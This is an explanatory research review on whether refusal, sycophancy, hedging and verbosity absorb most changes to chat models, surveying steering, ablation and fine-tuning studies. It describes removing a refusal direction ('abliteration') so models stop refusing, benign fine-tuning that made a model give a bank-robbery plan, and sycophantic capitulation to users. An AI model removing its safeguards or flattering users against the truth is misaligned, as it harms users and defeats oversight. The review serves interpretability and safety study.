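# Do a few assistant-style behaviors absorb most changes made to a chat model?

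## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A chat model is a language model that its developers have trained to converse as an assistant. Such models refuse certain requests, tend to agree with the user, qualify their statements, and often write more than a question needs. Some researchers suspect that these habits absorb most changes made to a model, meaning that they shift first and most even when the change had some other purpose.

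A small case shows where the suspicion comes from and why it is hard to settle. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, refuses when a user asks for instructions on robbing a bank. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, briefly trained the model further on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, and the retrained model opened its reply with a plan for the heist. The same amount of training on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, left the refusal in place. Nothing in either collection suggests that robbing banks is acceptable. So refusal changed without anyone aiming at it, as the suspicion would have it, but it changed under only one of two disturbances. (Cao and colleagues picked the request for illustration, out of a study of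 138 retrained models.)

### Chat models and the ways to disturb them

Developers build a chat model in two stages. They first train a network on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is roughly a word or part of one. The resulting base model continues text but has not been trained to answer questions as an assistant. Post-training then turns it into a chat model. This usually starts with example conversations, followed by preference training, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a "reward model" built to imitate people's judgments scores highly. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes the result as a model good at predicting what an assistant character would say.

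The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which the layers update one after another. The running total that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. A direction is a vector in this space along which some behavior or property varies. Researchers usually find one by a difference of means, subtracting the average activations over prompts that do not show a behavior from the average over prompts that do. Doing this with harmful and harmless requests gives the refusal direction, which strongly influences whether the model refuses. Software wraps each user message in a fixed template, and researchers tend to look for refusal at the template's last token because the model computes the first token of its answer there.

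All this depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode high-level concepts as directions. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gives some reason for caution. A single vector can raise or lower a model's tendency to agree with users because the different forms of that tendency share one dominant axis, but the vector does not separate those forms.

Here, a perturbation is any change to a chat model or its input. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write the operation as h′ = h + α·n·v, where h is the activation at one layer, v is the direction scaled to length one, n is the typical size of activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. Fine-tuning changes the weights by further training on new examples. LoRA, a version of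 fine-tuning that needs less compute, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds, giving W + BA. In the bank-robbery case, B had sixteen columns and A sixteen rows. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse, and it doesn't directly change the weights or activations. Rewording a prompt also counts as a perturbation.

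Because these experiments produce thousands of answers, researchers mostly use another language model to grade them. Cao and colleagues had a model sort each answer to a harmful request into refusal, deflection (a lecture or a safe substitute), compliance or incoherent text. Harmful compliance is the share of answers in the compliance group. A second judge model from a different family agreed with the first about compliance on 98.7% of the answers from the LoRA models, but no human labeled any answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judge models favored padded versions of an answer, while a Claude model leaned slightly the other way. This bias is especially important here because answer length is one of the behaviors suspected of absorbing changes. A perturbation that lengthens answers might therefore raise a judge's score for a different behavior.

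### The four behaviors

Refusal is the simplest of the four. The model declines a request, as with the bank.

Sycophancy is agreeing with the user instead of giving the answer the model would otherwise give. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, study two versions. In one, the user writes "I think the answer is B" above a question whose answer is C, and a model that would have chosen C chooses B. In the other, the model first answers correctly, the user objects with no more than "Are you sure?", and the model abandons its answer. Yao and colleagues treat these as separate behaviors, and *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) also supports the view that "sycophancy" names a fragmented set of behaviors. A report that sycophancy changed should therefore specify which kind.

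Hedging means softening a statement. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) gives "somewhat" and "possibly" as examples. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) isolate hedging with pairs of answers that have the same content, one stated flatly and one that begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A model's hedging may change while its underlying confidence stays the same. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that the two often don't match.

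Verbosity is length beyond what the question needs. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) write a shortest sufficient answer for each of 304 prompts and count the characters a model adds to it. If a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" is enough, so a 308-character reply scores 300. The median excess varied by an order of magnitude across 76 models. Hedges add characters, so this measure overlaps with the previous one, and anything that shortens answers will tend to remove hedges too.

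The usual reason for grouping these four behaviors is that preference training rewards a certain manner, but the evidence for this is mixed. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, and all of them scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. If that carries over to the chat models, the habit that post-training instills would be too little hedging. On length, one older reward model gave long answers higher scores, while several newer ones penalized them. The same habit may therefore shift in different directions when different chat models are changed.

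### Four parts of the claim

The claim is almost impossible to refute when stated loosely, because changing a chat model nearly always changes some assistant-style behavior. The claim contains four assertions, and each could be true while the others are false.

The concentration claim is that a few directions in a model's activations account for most of the change. To test it, a researcher can make a table with a row for each perturbation, a column for each behavior, and the size of the change in each cell, then count the independent patterns needed to reproduce the table. Ong and colleagues use the participation ratio, (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴, where each σ is the strength of one pattern. The ratio is 10 for ten equally strong patterns and 1 for a single pattern. A count far below that of a shuffled table would support the claim, but only if the leading patterns consist of refusal, sycophancy, hedging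 and length. The table would not be quite enough on its own, because it describes behavior and the claim is about activations. Stronger evidence would be that deleting a few directions prevents most of the change.

The claim is general only if those directions are the same for every perturbation. Spillover is a change in a behavior that the perturbation did not target, and drift is the part of spillover that stays the same whatever trait was targeted. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, estimate drift by averaging the change in one trait over all the training runs that targeted other traits. If the claim is general, drift should make up most of the spillover, and the profile of changes after fine-tuning should resemble the profile after steering or a jailbreak. One candidate for a common direction is the assistant axis,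 which according to *The Assistant Axis* tracks how far a model is operating in its default assistant character. Profiles that depend on the target or the method would count against generality, as would spillover that is mostly not drift. Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on insecure code, is an obvious case to examine for the second possibility. The mathematics training that did not change the bank refusal already rules out the strongest version of the claim, in which every perturbation weakens refusal.

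Priority is the prediction that, as the dose rises from zero, the assistant-style behaviors will change before others do. In fine-tuning, the number of training steps can serve as the dose. Priority fails if humor or the use of examples shifts at the same dose or a smaller one. Differences in measurement precision can bias this test, because researchers will detect a change sooner in a behavior they measure precisely than in one they measure badly. For example, length could seem to change before flattery only because a program counts characters without error, whereas a judge's flattery scores are noisy.

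The origin claim is that post-training created these directions. Testing it requires the chat model's base model. The claim holds if the base model lacks both the behavior and the direction and they appear at an identifiable stage of post-training, and it fails if the base model already has them. Yao and colleagues list earlier studies that variously trace sycophancy to the base model's own training, to training on example conversations, and to preference training. The LessWrong post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* reports that steering vectors alone, with every weight frozen, made Qwen3-4B-Base act consistently as an assistant and end its turns properly. Those vectors had to be trained, so the result doesn't prove that base models are already assistants. It does suggest that post-training may bring out a character the base model can already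 produce, which would be a weaker sense of origin.

### The ideal test

To settle the question, a researcher would pick a perturbation unrelated to the four behaviors, such as training on mathematics. They would choose a long list of behaviors in advance, measure them all in the same units at several doses of the perturbation, and repeat the experiment with a matched control, which is a perturbation of the same size and form that lacks the ingredient being tested.

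Ong and colleagues come closest. They chose 67 behaviors in advance, ranging from coding habits to the handling of borderline requests, and built a steering vector for each. On three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behavior they were built for. They applied those vectors at five strengths, drew four answers per prompt at each strength, and had an independent judge score every answer on all 67 behaviors. Each cell of the table is the slope of one behavior's score against the strength of one vector. As a control, they steered with random directions, which moved scores by about 0.007 points on a scale from 1 to 4, below the smallest effect the design could detect (0.10 to 0.12 points). The control was small (six cells, one random seed), though it used 7.5 times the ordinary strength.

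The design falls short as a test of this claim because it covers only steering and draws its vectors from the same list as its measurements. That list includes strict refusal and minimal answers, so many of the perturbations are themselves assistant-style behaviors.

The choice of common units can decide the result. Hunter and colleagues score traits from 0 to 100, convert each score to log-odds, and divide by the trait's spread across prompts. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so before the division, a rise from 95 to 99 counts about eight times as much as a rise from 50 to 54. In *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of steering's side effects, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) prefer raw differences for untargeted behaviors, because dividing by the remaining room for improvement would make a change from 99% to 100% look as large as a change from 0% to 100%. Both choices are defensible,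 so a ranking of behaviors that holds under only one of them is weak evidence that any behavior moves most.

A related problem is that answer-change rates depend on how strongly a model favored its own answer at the start, as Yao and colleagues show for sycophancy. They define the gap as log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer), and the push as the amount by which the user's suggestion shrinks that gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 0.80 and the suggested one 0.10, a gap of 2.1, while another gives them 0.50 and 0.40, a gap of 0.2. A push of 1 would change only the second model's answer. Yao and colleagues therefore compare items with similar starting gaps, and the same precaution makes sense for any behavior that researchers score as present or absent.

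Fine-tuning has no direct counterpart to a random vector, so the matched control is a neutral dataset. Hunter and colleagues built three, using the same format as their trait datasets but designing them to elicit "nothing in particular". Without a training run on neutral data, researchers can't distinguish the effect of training on cooperation, for example, from the effect of training on any dataset.

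### Two rival explanations

Assistant-style behaviors may seem to absorb most changes because they are what researchers measure. Ong and colleagues observe that people usually check for side effects using a few hand-picked metrics. Siu and colleagues, for instance, cover refusal, sycophancy, bias, hallucination and reasoning. That is sensible for a safety benchmark, but it doesn't show whether refusal changes more than, say, the use of analogies. There is also plenty of research on refusal and a substantial amount on sycophancy, but little on hedging or length. Researchers can rule out this explanation only by measuring a broad list of behaviors chosen in advance, including ones nobody suspects of absorbing changes.

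The other rival explanation is that refusal changes more because it starts at an extreme rate. Before any retraining, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests that Cao and colleagues gave it, so its compliance rate could rise a lot but had almost no room to fall. Any damage that makes a model's answers a little more random will pull extreme rates toward the middle. Refusal would then appear to be specially sensitive only because of its starting rate.

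Hunter and colleagues made a first attempt to separate this pull toward the middle from a real return to the base model. In the chat model Qwen3.5-9B, drift across 24 traits correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the chat model. Controlling for each trait's starting level reduced the correlation to 0.72. The pull therefore seems to explain part of the pattern but leave much of it unexplained, though this evidence comes from one model with a single run per trait. Behaviors that are equally extreme in the base model and the chat model would give a sharper test, because a pull toward the middle should change them and a return to the base model should not.

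## How refusal, sycophancy, hedging and length are represented inside chat models

If a few directions absorb most changes to a chat model, then refusal, sycophancy, hedging and length should each correspond to one direction or a few. Researchers have good evidence of this for refusal, conflicting results for sycophancy, and only a handful of experiments for hedging and length, mostly on small models.

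### Extracting and testing a direction

To find a refusal direction by a difference of means, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, took 128 harmful requests from collections of adversarial prompts and 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca. They ran every prompt through the model and recorded the activations h at each layer, at the template tokens that follow the user's message. For one layer and one token position, the steering vector is

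s = (1/|D_harm|) Σ h(p) − (1/|D_safe|) Σ h(q),

where p runs over the harmful prompts in D_harm and q over the harmless ones in D_safe. Averaging cancels most of what varies within each set, such as the topic of a particular request, and keeps whatever differs between the sets. Because each combination of layer and position yields its own vector, the researchers end up with many candidates and keep the one that steers best. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that was the vector from layer 15 at the last token before the answer.

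Researchers can then test the vector s by adding a multiple of it to the model's activation h, which gives h′ = h + αs. A positive α should make the model refuse harmless requests, and a negative α should make it answer harmful ones.

The other test, ablation, removes the direction from the activation h. Let r be the vector scaled to length one. The dot product h·r is the activation's coordinate along r, and ablation subtracts that component: h′ = h − (h·r)r. If r is (1, 0), ablation turns the activation (3, 2) into (0, 2). Researchers often do this at every layer, since a later layer could otherwise add the component back. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) treats addition as a test of whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behavior, and ablation as evidence about whether it is necessary.

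The method is limited because the vector captures every systematic difference between the two sets, including unwanted ones. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in their content as well as in the answers they get, so a "refusal direction" may partly encode the harmfulness of the request.

The other weakness is overfitting. An activation has thousands of dimensions, so with only a few dozen examples a difference of means will separate almost any two groups, including meaningless ones. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* demonstrates this with 52 conversations about 13 questions. It measures success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of the behavior scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen counterexample (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The direction scored 0.81 on the examples used to build it, but only 0.53 on conversations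 about questions that had been held out.

### Refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports that adding one direction makes models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it suppresses their refusal of harmful ones. This result led to "abliteration", the practice of removing the direction from open models so that they stop refusing.

Others have replicated this finding. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) extracted the refusal direction from Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On 64 harmful prompts not used in the extraction, the average log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt were 4.9, or a probability of about 99%. Ablating the direction at layer 15 alone lowered them to −4.1, or about 2%. When the model wrote out its answers, ablation cut refusals from 94% to 6% in one test and from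 98% to 31% in another.

Later work disputes the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found several independent directions that control it, and whole cones of such directions. A cone is the set of all sums of non-negative multiples of a few basis vectors, so a two-dimensional cone is a wedge. On this account, the 2024 vector is one of many that would have worked.

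Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, asked whether models represent different kinds of refusal as different directions. They assembled eleven sets of prompts that models decline, including harmful requests, requests for abilities the model lacks, requests too vague to answer, and harmless requests with alarming wording. They computed a direction for each set from 32 of its prompts and 32 benign ones. In Gemma-2-9B-it, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

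Yet steering along any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect. The test set had 200 prompts, and the unsteered models refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. Strong steering along any of the directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each group. The wording of the refusals varied by direction. For instance, a direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced answers about not being human, while one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

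Results at that strength are weak evidence that the directions are equivalent, because any two vectors strong enough to make a model refuse everything will look alike. Joad and colleagues also tried lower strengths and saw much the same trade-off between refusing harmful and benign prompts, although the directions from non-safety refusals took effect a little more gradually. The clear exception was the direction from incomplete requests on Qwen-7B-Chat, which left refusal at 50% of harmful prompts and 47% of benign ones, about where it had been before steering.

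The directions differed much more when ablated. On a pool of prompts covering all eleven categories, removing any one category's direction from Gemma undid at most 14% of its refusals, while removing one direction built from a mixture of all the categories undid 81%. Removing the mixed direction also undid 87% of refusals in Qwen and 70% in Llama, although a few single-category directions did fairly well in Qwen too. (Removing the main safety direction undid only 2% to 14% on this pool. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that removing it made safety-style refusals collapse, unless the pool contained few of them.) Removing one direction can therefore eliminate most refusals, but only if that direction is built from a broad enough sample.

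Different directions can have the same effect partly because they overlap. Pushing an activation by 10 along one vector also moves it by 5 along any vector that has a cosine of 0.5 with the first. This is a large overlap in a space of several thousand dimensions, where two random vectors nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

Part of the explanation seems to be that the later layers process different vectors in much the same way. Cheng and colleagues compared the difference-of-means vector with two trained vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, the researchers then looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that carries the vector's effect to the output. About a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of the difference-of-means vector's effect, while random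 circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%. The circuits for the different vectors overlapped by roughly 90%, and each vector still worked when it could act only through a circuit found with another vector.

Joad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using sparse autoencoders, which express an activation as a sum of a few learned features. A small set of features recurred across all the kinds of refusal, while many rarer ones were associated with particular topics or styles.

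Wang and colleagues call a behavior t-dimensional if control improves with each added steering direction up to t, then levels off. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by adding and ablating sets of one, two, three and five directions. A single direction was enough to control refusal of harmful requests, and more directions added little. Different ways of computing that direction worked about equally well, as one would expect if refusal directions form a cone.

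They then tested what they call general refusal, in which a system instruction tells the model to decline every request, including a question about nuclear fission. Even five directions did not control it reliably. Ablation did not remove the refusals in Llama, and it made Qwen's answers less coherent. Ablating the safety directions also had little effect on general refusal.

This may mean that refusing on instruction is a more complicated state than refusing because a request is harmful. It may also be a product of the method. Wang and colleagues took the safety contrast from prompts but the general contrast from the last token of a finished refusal or answer. A vector from the end of a text may represent what the model has just written rather than its decision to write it. Extracting the general contrast at the end of the prompt, with and without the instruction to refuse, would show which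 explanation is right.

In models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, the concentration claim has solid support for refusals of harmful requests, which are the refusals that matter most in the fine-tuning and jailbreak literature. But "the refusal direction" can mean any of a family of vectors, and refusals for other reasons are partly represented outside that family.

### Sycophancy

Many directions produce much the same refusal behavior. Sycophancy, by contrast, may be closer to a group of behaviors that partly share a direction.

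The case for a common direction comes from *Gotta Catch them all*, which gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure. System prompts put the model in one of three modes: agreeing out of warmth, agreeing to win approval through flattery, or agreeing to avoid conflict. The paper isolated each mode's effect by subtracting the activation that the same situation produced under a neutral prompt. The strongest directions in the resulting differences were nearly parallel across modes. The modes also differed along weaker directions, consistently enough for a linear classifier to tell them apart perfectly from layer 14 onward. A judge that saw only the text could identify the mode just 58% of the time.

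The common axis may partly result from the design. All three personas included a trait called flexibility, a readiness to accommodate others, so some similarity was bound to appear. The differences are harder to attribute to the design, because a classifier still separated the modes with 97% accuracy when the personas were removed and only the situations applied pressure.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true one, and praise for the user. In a typical test item, the user asserts that 18 − 12 = 5. The researchers kept only items that the model could answer correctly when nobody suggested an answer. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but by layer 25 this had dropped to about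 0.07. The praise direction's cosine similarity with each of the other two stayed below 0.2 at every layer.

Steering mostly changed these behaviors separately. Adding the false-agreement vector increased false agreement and left praise and true agreement largely unchanged, and the other two vectors were similarly selective. Smaller Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern.

These results conflict less than they seem to. In *Gotta Catch them all*, the model also agreed when it flattered, so the flattery direction had to include agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues varied praise and agreement independently, which made it possible to separate the two. However, the split they found between true and false agreement may not reflect deference to the user. In these datasets the two differ in whether the statement is true, so a direction that encodes only truth would also separate them.

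Whether steering can separate sycophantic agreement from agreement with facts depends on where it is applied. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of 25 topics. For example, one user claimed that cats were better than dogs, and another claimed the opposite. On some topics the model agreed with both users, which is a better sign of sycophancy than agreement with one. Buchan then used a vector from layer 8 to steer the model away from agreement. Agreement on the sycophantic topics and agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, had both started above 90%. The first fell by 89% and the second by 14%.

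If Llama-3-8B resembles the models that Vennemeyer and colleagues studied, true and false agreement have barely separated as early as layer 8, so a steering vector from that layer should reduce both. Moving the intervention later is not a simple fix, because steering at layer 24 did almost nothing in Buchan's experiment. Buchan also reports that the two kinds of agreement already occupy distinct regions at layer 8, but one kind concerned pets and hot drinks and the other concerned vaccines and the moon landing, so the separation may reflect topic.

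Giving in to pushback has been the hardest form of sycophancy to locate inside models. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* studied Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which switched from a correct trivia answer to a wrong one in 42% and 43% of challenges. The study compared conversations about the same question in which the model gave in or held firm, and looked for a direction in the activations just before the reply that separated the two. On held-out questions, the best direction reached an AUROC of 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, below the preset threshold of 0.70. The procedure itself worked, since it detected whether the prompt contained pushback with a perfect score of 1.0.

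The models were very small and were examined at only one token position, so larger models might well have such a direction. The comparison was also unusually strict. Two challenges to the same answer are worded nearly alike, so a direction that separates them must reflect what the model is about to do. A difference of means between harmful and harmless requests can also pick up differences in their wording. Few of the directions reported for other behaviors have been tested as strictly.

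### Expressed uncertainty and answer length

The main evidence on hedging comes from *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer short factual questions several times each, and used a larger model to score how much doubt each answer expressed. They then averaged the chat models' activations on the questions whose answers expressed the most doubt, and subtracted the average for those whose answers expressed the least, to get a direction for expressed uncertainty.

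In all three models, adding the vector made answers more doubtful and subtracting it made them more assertive. A vector from one collection of trivia questions also worked on two others. Expressed uncertainty was only moderately related to the model's actual uncertainty, which Ji and colleagues estimated from how much the meaning of its answers varied between attempts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.59 across collections.

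The two groups contain different questions, so the vector might also encode something like how obscure a question is. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that would avoid this by taking the contrast within each question, so that difficulty and topic cancel out.

A model can express doubt in other ways, and these may have directions of their own. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports vectors that raise or lower the confidence rating a model gives its answer. The answers were only a few tokens long and a check found no hedging words in them, so the vectors can't simply be vectors for "maybe" and "perhaps". *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) gives a single example in which a vector for ambiguity led a model to remark that a question about the current Dalai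 Lama's birth "can be slightly ambiguous". Short trivia answers leave very little room to hedge, and none of these experiments establishes that hedging in a long, ordinary answer has a direction.

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the remaining length of a model's answer, in tokens, from its activations. A probe using only activations from the end of the prompt beat the best constant guess for every model and dataset they tried. On school mathematics problems, its error for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for the constant guess. Surface features of the prompt, such as its length and vocabulary, were enough to achieve about half of that improvement.

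They then steered along the probe's direction at layer 24. Average answer length ranged from 155 tokens at one end of the steering range to 283 at the other, compared with 227 without steering. This is suggestive, but they tested only one model and one dataset, chose the layer after seeing results for three layers, and did not try a random vector of the same size. At layer 8, steering that should have lengthened the answers shortened them. They also did not measure whether the answers were still correct, so some of the shorter ones may just have left out steps.

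*Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) locates the representation of output length in individual units of the second layer's attention output. Scaling those units changed the length of the output without making it less informative.

Even a firm result of this kind would not be enough to support the claim. A hard problem takes more tokens than an easy one, so a model can represent how much of a solution remains without having a general tendency to pad. To find a direction for verbosity, a researcher would contrast padded and concise answers to the same question.

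### Do the directions overlap?

The four behaviors could each have a separate direction, or they could all share one. The most direct way to find out would be to extract a direction for each behavior in the same model, at the same layer and token position, and compare them, but the available evidence is less direct.

The answer "I don't know" seems to be both a hedge and a refusal. When Ji and colleagues used their vector to match expressed doubt to actual uncertainty, the models gave fewer confident false answers but also declined to answer more often. The share of unanswered questions rose from 19% to 28% in Llama and from 8% to 21% in Mistral. Declining to answer out of uncertainty differs from refusing for safety reasons. In the study by Joad and colleagues, the directions for safety refusals formed one cluster, and those for refusing requests that were vague or beyond the model's abilities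 formed another. A hedging direction might lie closer to the second cluster, but these two studies alone don't show whether it does.

Sycophancy and length look more separate, at least in one model. When Buchan steered Llama-3-8B against agreement, its average response length did not systematically decline until the steering was strong enough to make the output incoherent. Sycophancy and hedging may be closer, since *Gotta Catch them all* describes the expected style of its conflict-avoiding mode as "hedged, cautious deference". Refusal may also overlap with behaviors outside these four. Buchan cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which steering for seemingly neutral traits changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, and the size of the change depended on the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the refusal direction.

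To show that hedging and refusal are independent, researchers would have to steer each one and measure the effect on both. A low cosine between their directions would not be enough. The refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared had cosines as low as 0.10 and still acted through nearly the same circuit. Two directions can therefore look separate where a researcher extracts them but converge later in the model.

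### Comparison across model families

If post-training creates these directions, and most developers post-train in broadly similar ways, one might expect models from different companies to share them. The directions are hard to compare across models because two models' activations may contain different quantities of numbers, and even when the quantities match, the tenth number in one does not correspond to the tenth number in the other.

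Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, compare directions across models using a fixed set of 300 reference prompts, which they call anchors. For each model, they record the activation that every anchor produces and subtract the average of these activations from each one. They then describe a direction by its cosine with each of the 300 results. This gives a list of 300 numbers whatever the size of the model, and lists from different models can be compared directly.

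Kim and Han applied this method to ten behavioral axes, including refusal and sycophancy but not hedging or length, in one model from each of five families. Across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, directions for the same behavior had an average cosine of 0.79. Gemma's directions averaged only 0.19 with those of the other four, and some pointed the opposite way. Kim and Han could also use other models' directions to rebuild a direction in a target model, needing only the target's responses to the anchors. Steering along rebuilt directions raised refusal rates by up to 46 percentage points.

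The 0.79 similarity across families is probably too high, because Kim and Han chose the layer in each model that maximized it. Several of the axes also contrast texts on different subjects, such as toxic comments and news reports, which models trained on similar text should represent similarly regardless of post-training. Even the refusal axis contrasts harmful requests with benign ones, and it lies near the toxicity axis in the shared space, so again it may encode harmful content as much as refusal. The steering result is harder to dismiss, because the rebuilt vector changed whether the model refused.

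A common direction does not guarantee common behavior either. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Qwen gave up correct answers more often when the user simply doubted them (50%) than when the user was upset (38%). Llama did so less often when the user simply doubted them (38%) than when the user was upset (52%). Rewording a challenge could therefore increase this kind of sycophancy in one model and decrease it in the other.

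### Control is not the same as normal use

Most of the experiments so far show that a researcher can change a behavior by pushing the model along a direction. But the claim that a few behaviors absorb most changes requires that a perturbation changes the model's behavior *because* it moves the model along that direction.

Steering along a direction can change a behavior even if natural inputs don't affect the behavior through that direction. Suppose that, for small changes, a change Δh in the activation changes a behavior's score by w·Δh, where w is a vector of sensitivities. Steering along a unit vector v with strength α then changes the score by α(w·v), so any of the infinitely many directions not perpendicular to w can control the behavior, given a large enough α. When an input causes the change Δh, the part of the score change that passes through v is (w·v)(v·Δh), which depends on whether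 the input moves the activation along v.

Suppose the score is the dot product of the activation with w = (1, 1), and we steer along v = (1, 0). A prompt that moves the activation by (0.3, 0.7) raises the score by 1, of which 0.3 comes through v. A prompt that moves it by (0, 1) also raises the score by 1, but none of that comes through v. Steering along v works equally well in both cases, so we can't tell from its success how much of a prompt's effect comes through v.

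Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured this difference in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For refusal, they disabled a set of connections that builds up the refusal coordinate in the early layers, and the log-odds of refusal fell from 4.9 to −9.7. They then restored only that coordinate at layer 15 and left everything else damaged. The log-odds rose to 4.1, recovering 94% of the loss. One number per token therefore carried nearly all of the refusal signal that the damage had removed. The test somewhat favors this outcome because the researchers had identified the connections by their contribution to that coordinate.

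The results for sycophancy were different. Steering along the sycophancy direction cut the judged score from 80 to 39 out of 100. To study how the behavior arises without steering, the researchers ran each question with an instruction to be sycophantic and again with an instruction not to be. They then copied parts of the second run's activations (h⁻) into the first run's (h⁺). Replacing only the coordinate along the sycophancy direction v, using h⁺ + v(v·(h⁻ − h⁺)), removed 30% of the difference between the runs in how strongly the model preferred a sycophantic answer to a normal one. Replacing everything except that coordinate removed 49%, and replacing the whole activation removed 81%. Most of the instruction's effect at that layer therefore bypassed the steering direction. The experiment tested only sycophancy produced by an explicit instruction, and spontaneous flattery might arise differently.

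*Gotta Catch them all* reports an even wider gap between the effects of adding and removing directions. Adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the shift toward the flattery mode and 86% of the shift toward the warm one. Removing the same kind of directions from runs that were already sycophantic changed the output by less than 7%. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since the model carries the information in several places and deleting one copy does little. On length, Merzouk and colleagues caution that their steering result does not show that a model uses its own estimate of the remaining length when it isn't steered.

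The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning and the other perturbations. Training on mathematics might weaken refusal by moving activations along the refusal direction, by moving them along another direction that also affects refusal, or by changing how later layers respond to the same activations, which amounts to changing w. Refusal would drop in all three cases, but the refusal direction would have absorbed the change only in the first. A researcher could tell the cases apart by recording the refusal coordinate on the same prompts before and after training, then restoring its old value in the retrained model and counting how many refusals return.

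## Prompts, long conversations and jailbreaks

A prompt doesn't change a chat model's weights, so it can only affect the model's behavior through the activations. Researchers can run the same weights on two inputs and measure how the activations differ. If one direction absorbs most changes, it should appear in these comparisons. The best-known candidate is the assistant axis, which researchers found while trying to map the characters a model can play.

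### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had another model write 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, ghost and hive, and five system prompts for each role (a system prompt is an instruction placed before the conversation). Each of the three models answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, so each gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers included a question about how the model views people who take credit for others' work because an acerbic character and a diplomatic one should answer it differently.

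A judge model then sorted the answers by whether the model had fully taken on the role, had partly taken it on while still calling itself an AI, or had not taken it on. For each role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the fully role-played answers, and separately over those of the partly role-played ones. This produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model. Because the model answered the same questions in every role, the differences between the averages come mostly from the roles.

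The researchers compared the vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ most, and so on. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance among roles. If the 377 vectors varied equally in every possible direction, reaching 70% would take more than 260 components. Some of this concentration comes from the design, because many roles resemble each other and a single role can contribute two vectors, but the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it.

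The first component was nearly the same in all three models. It had the consultant, evaluator and reviewer roles at one end and the bard, ghost and bohemian roles at the other. The models' default character, which the researchers measured with no role assigned, was almost at the consultant extreme. It was somewhere in the middle on the other leading components.

Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the fully role-played vectors. At the middle layer, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model. They recommend using the difference of means because the first component might represent something else in another model.

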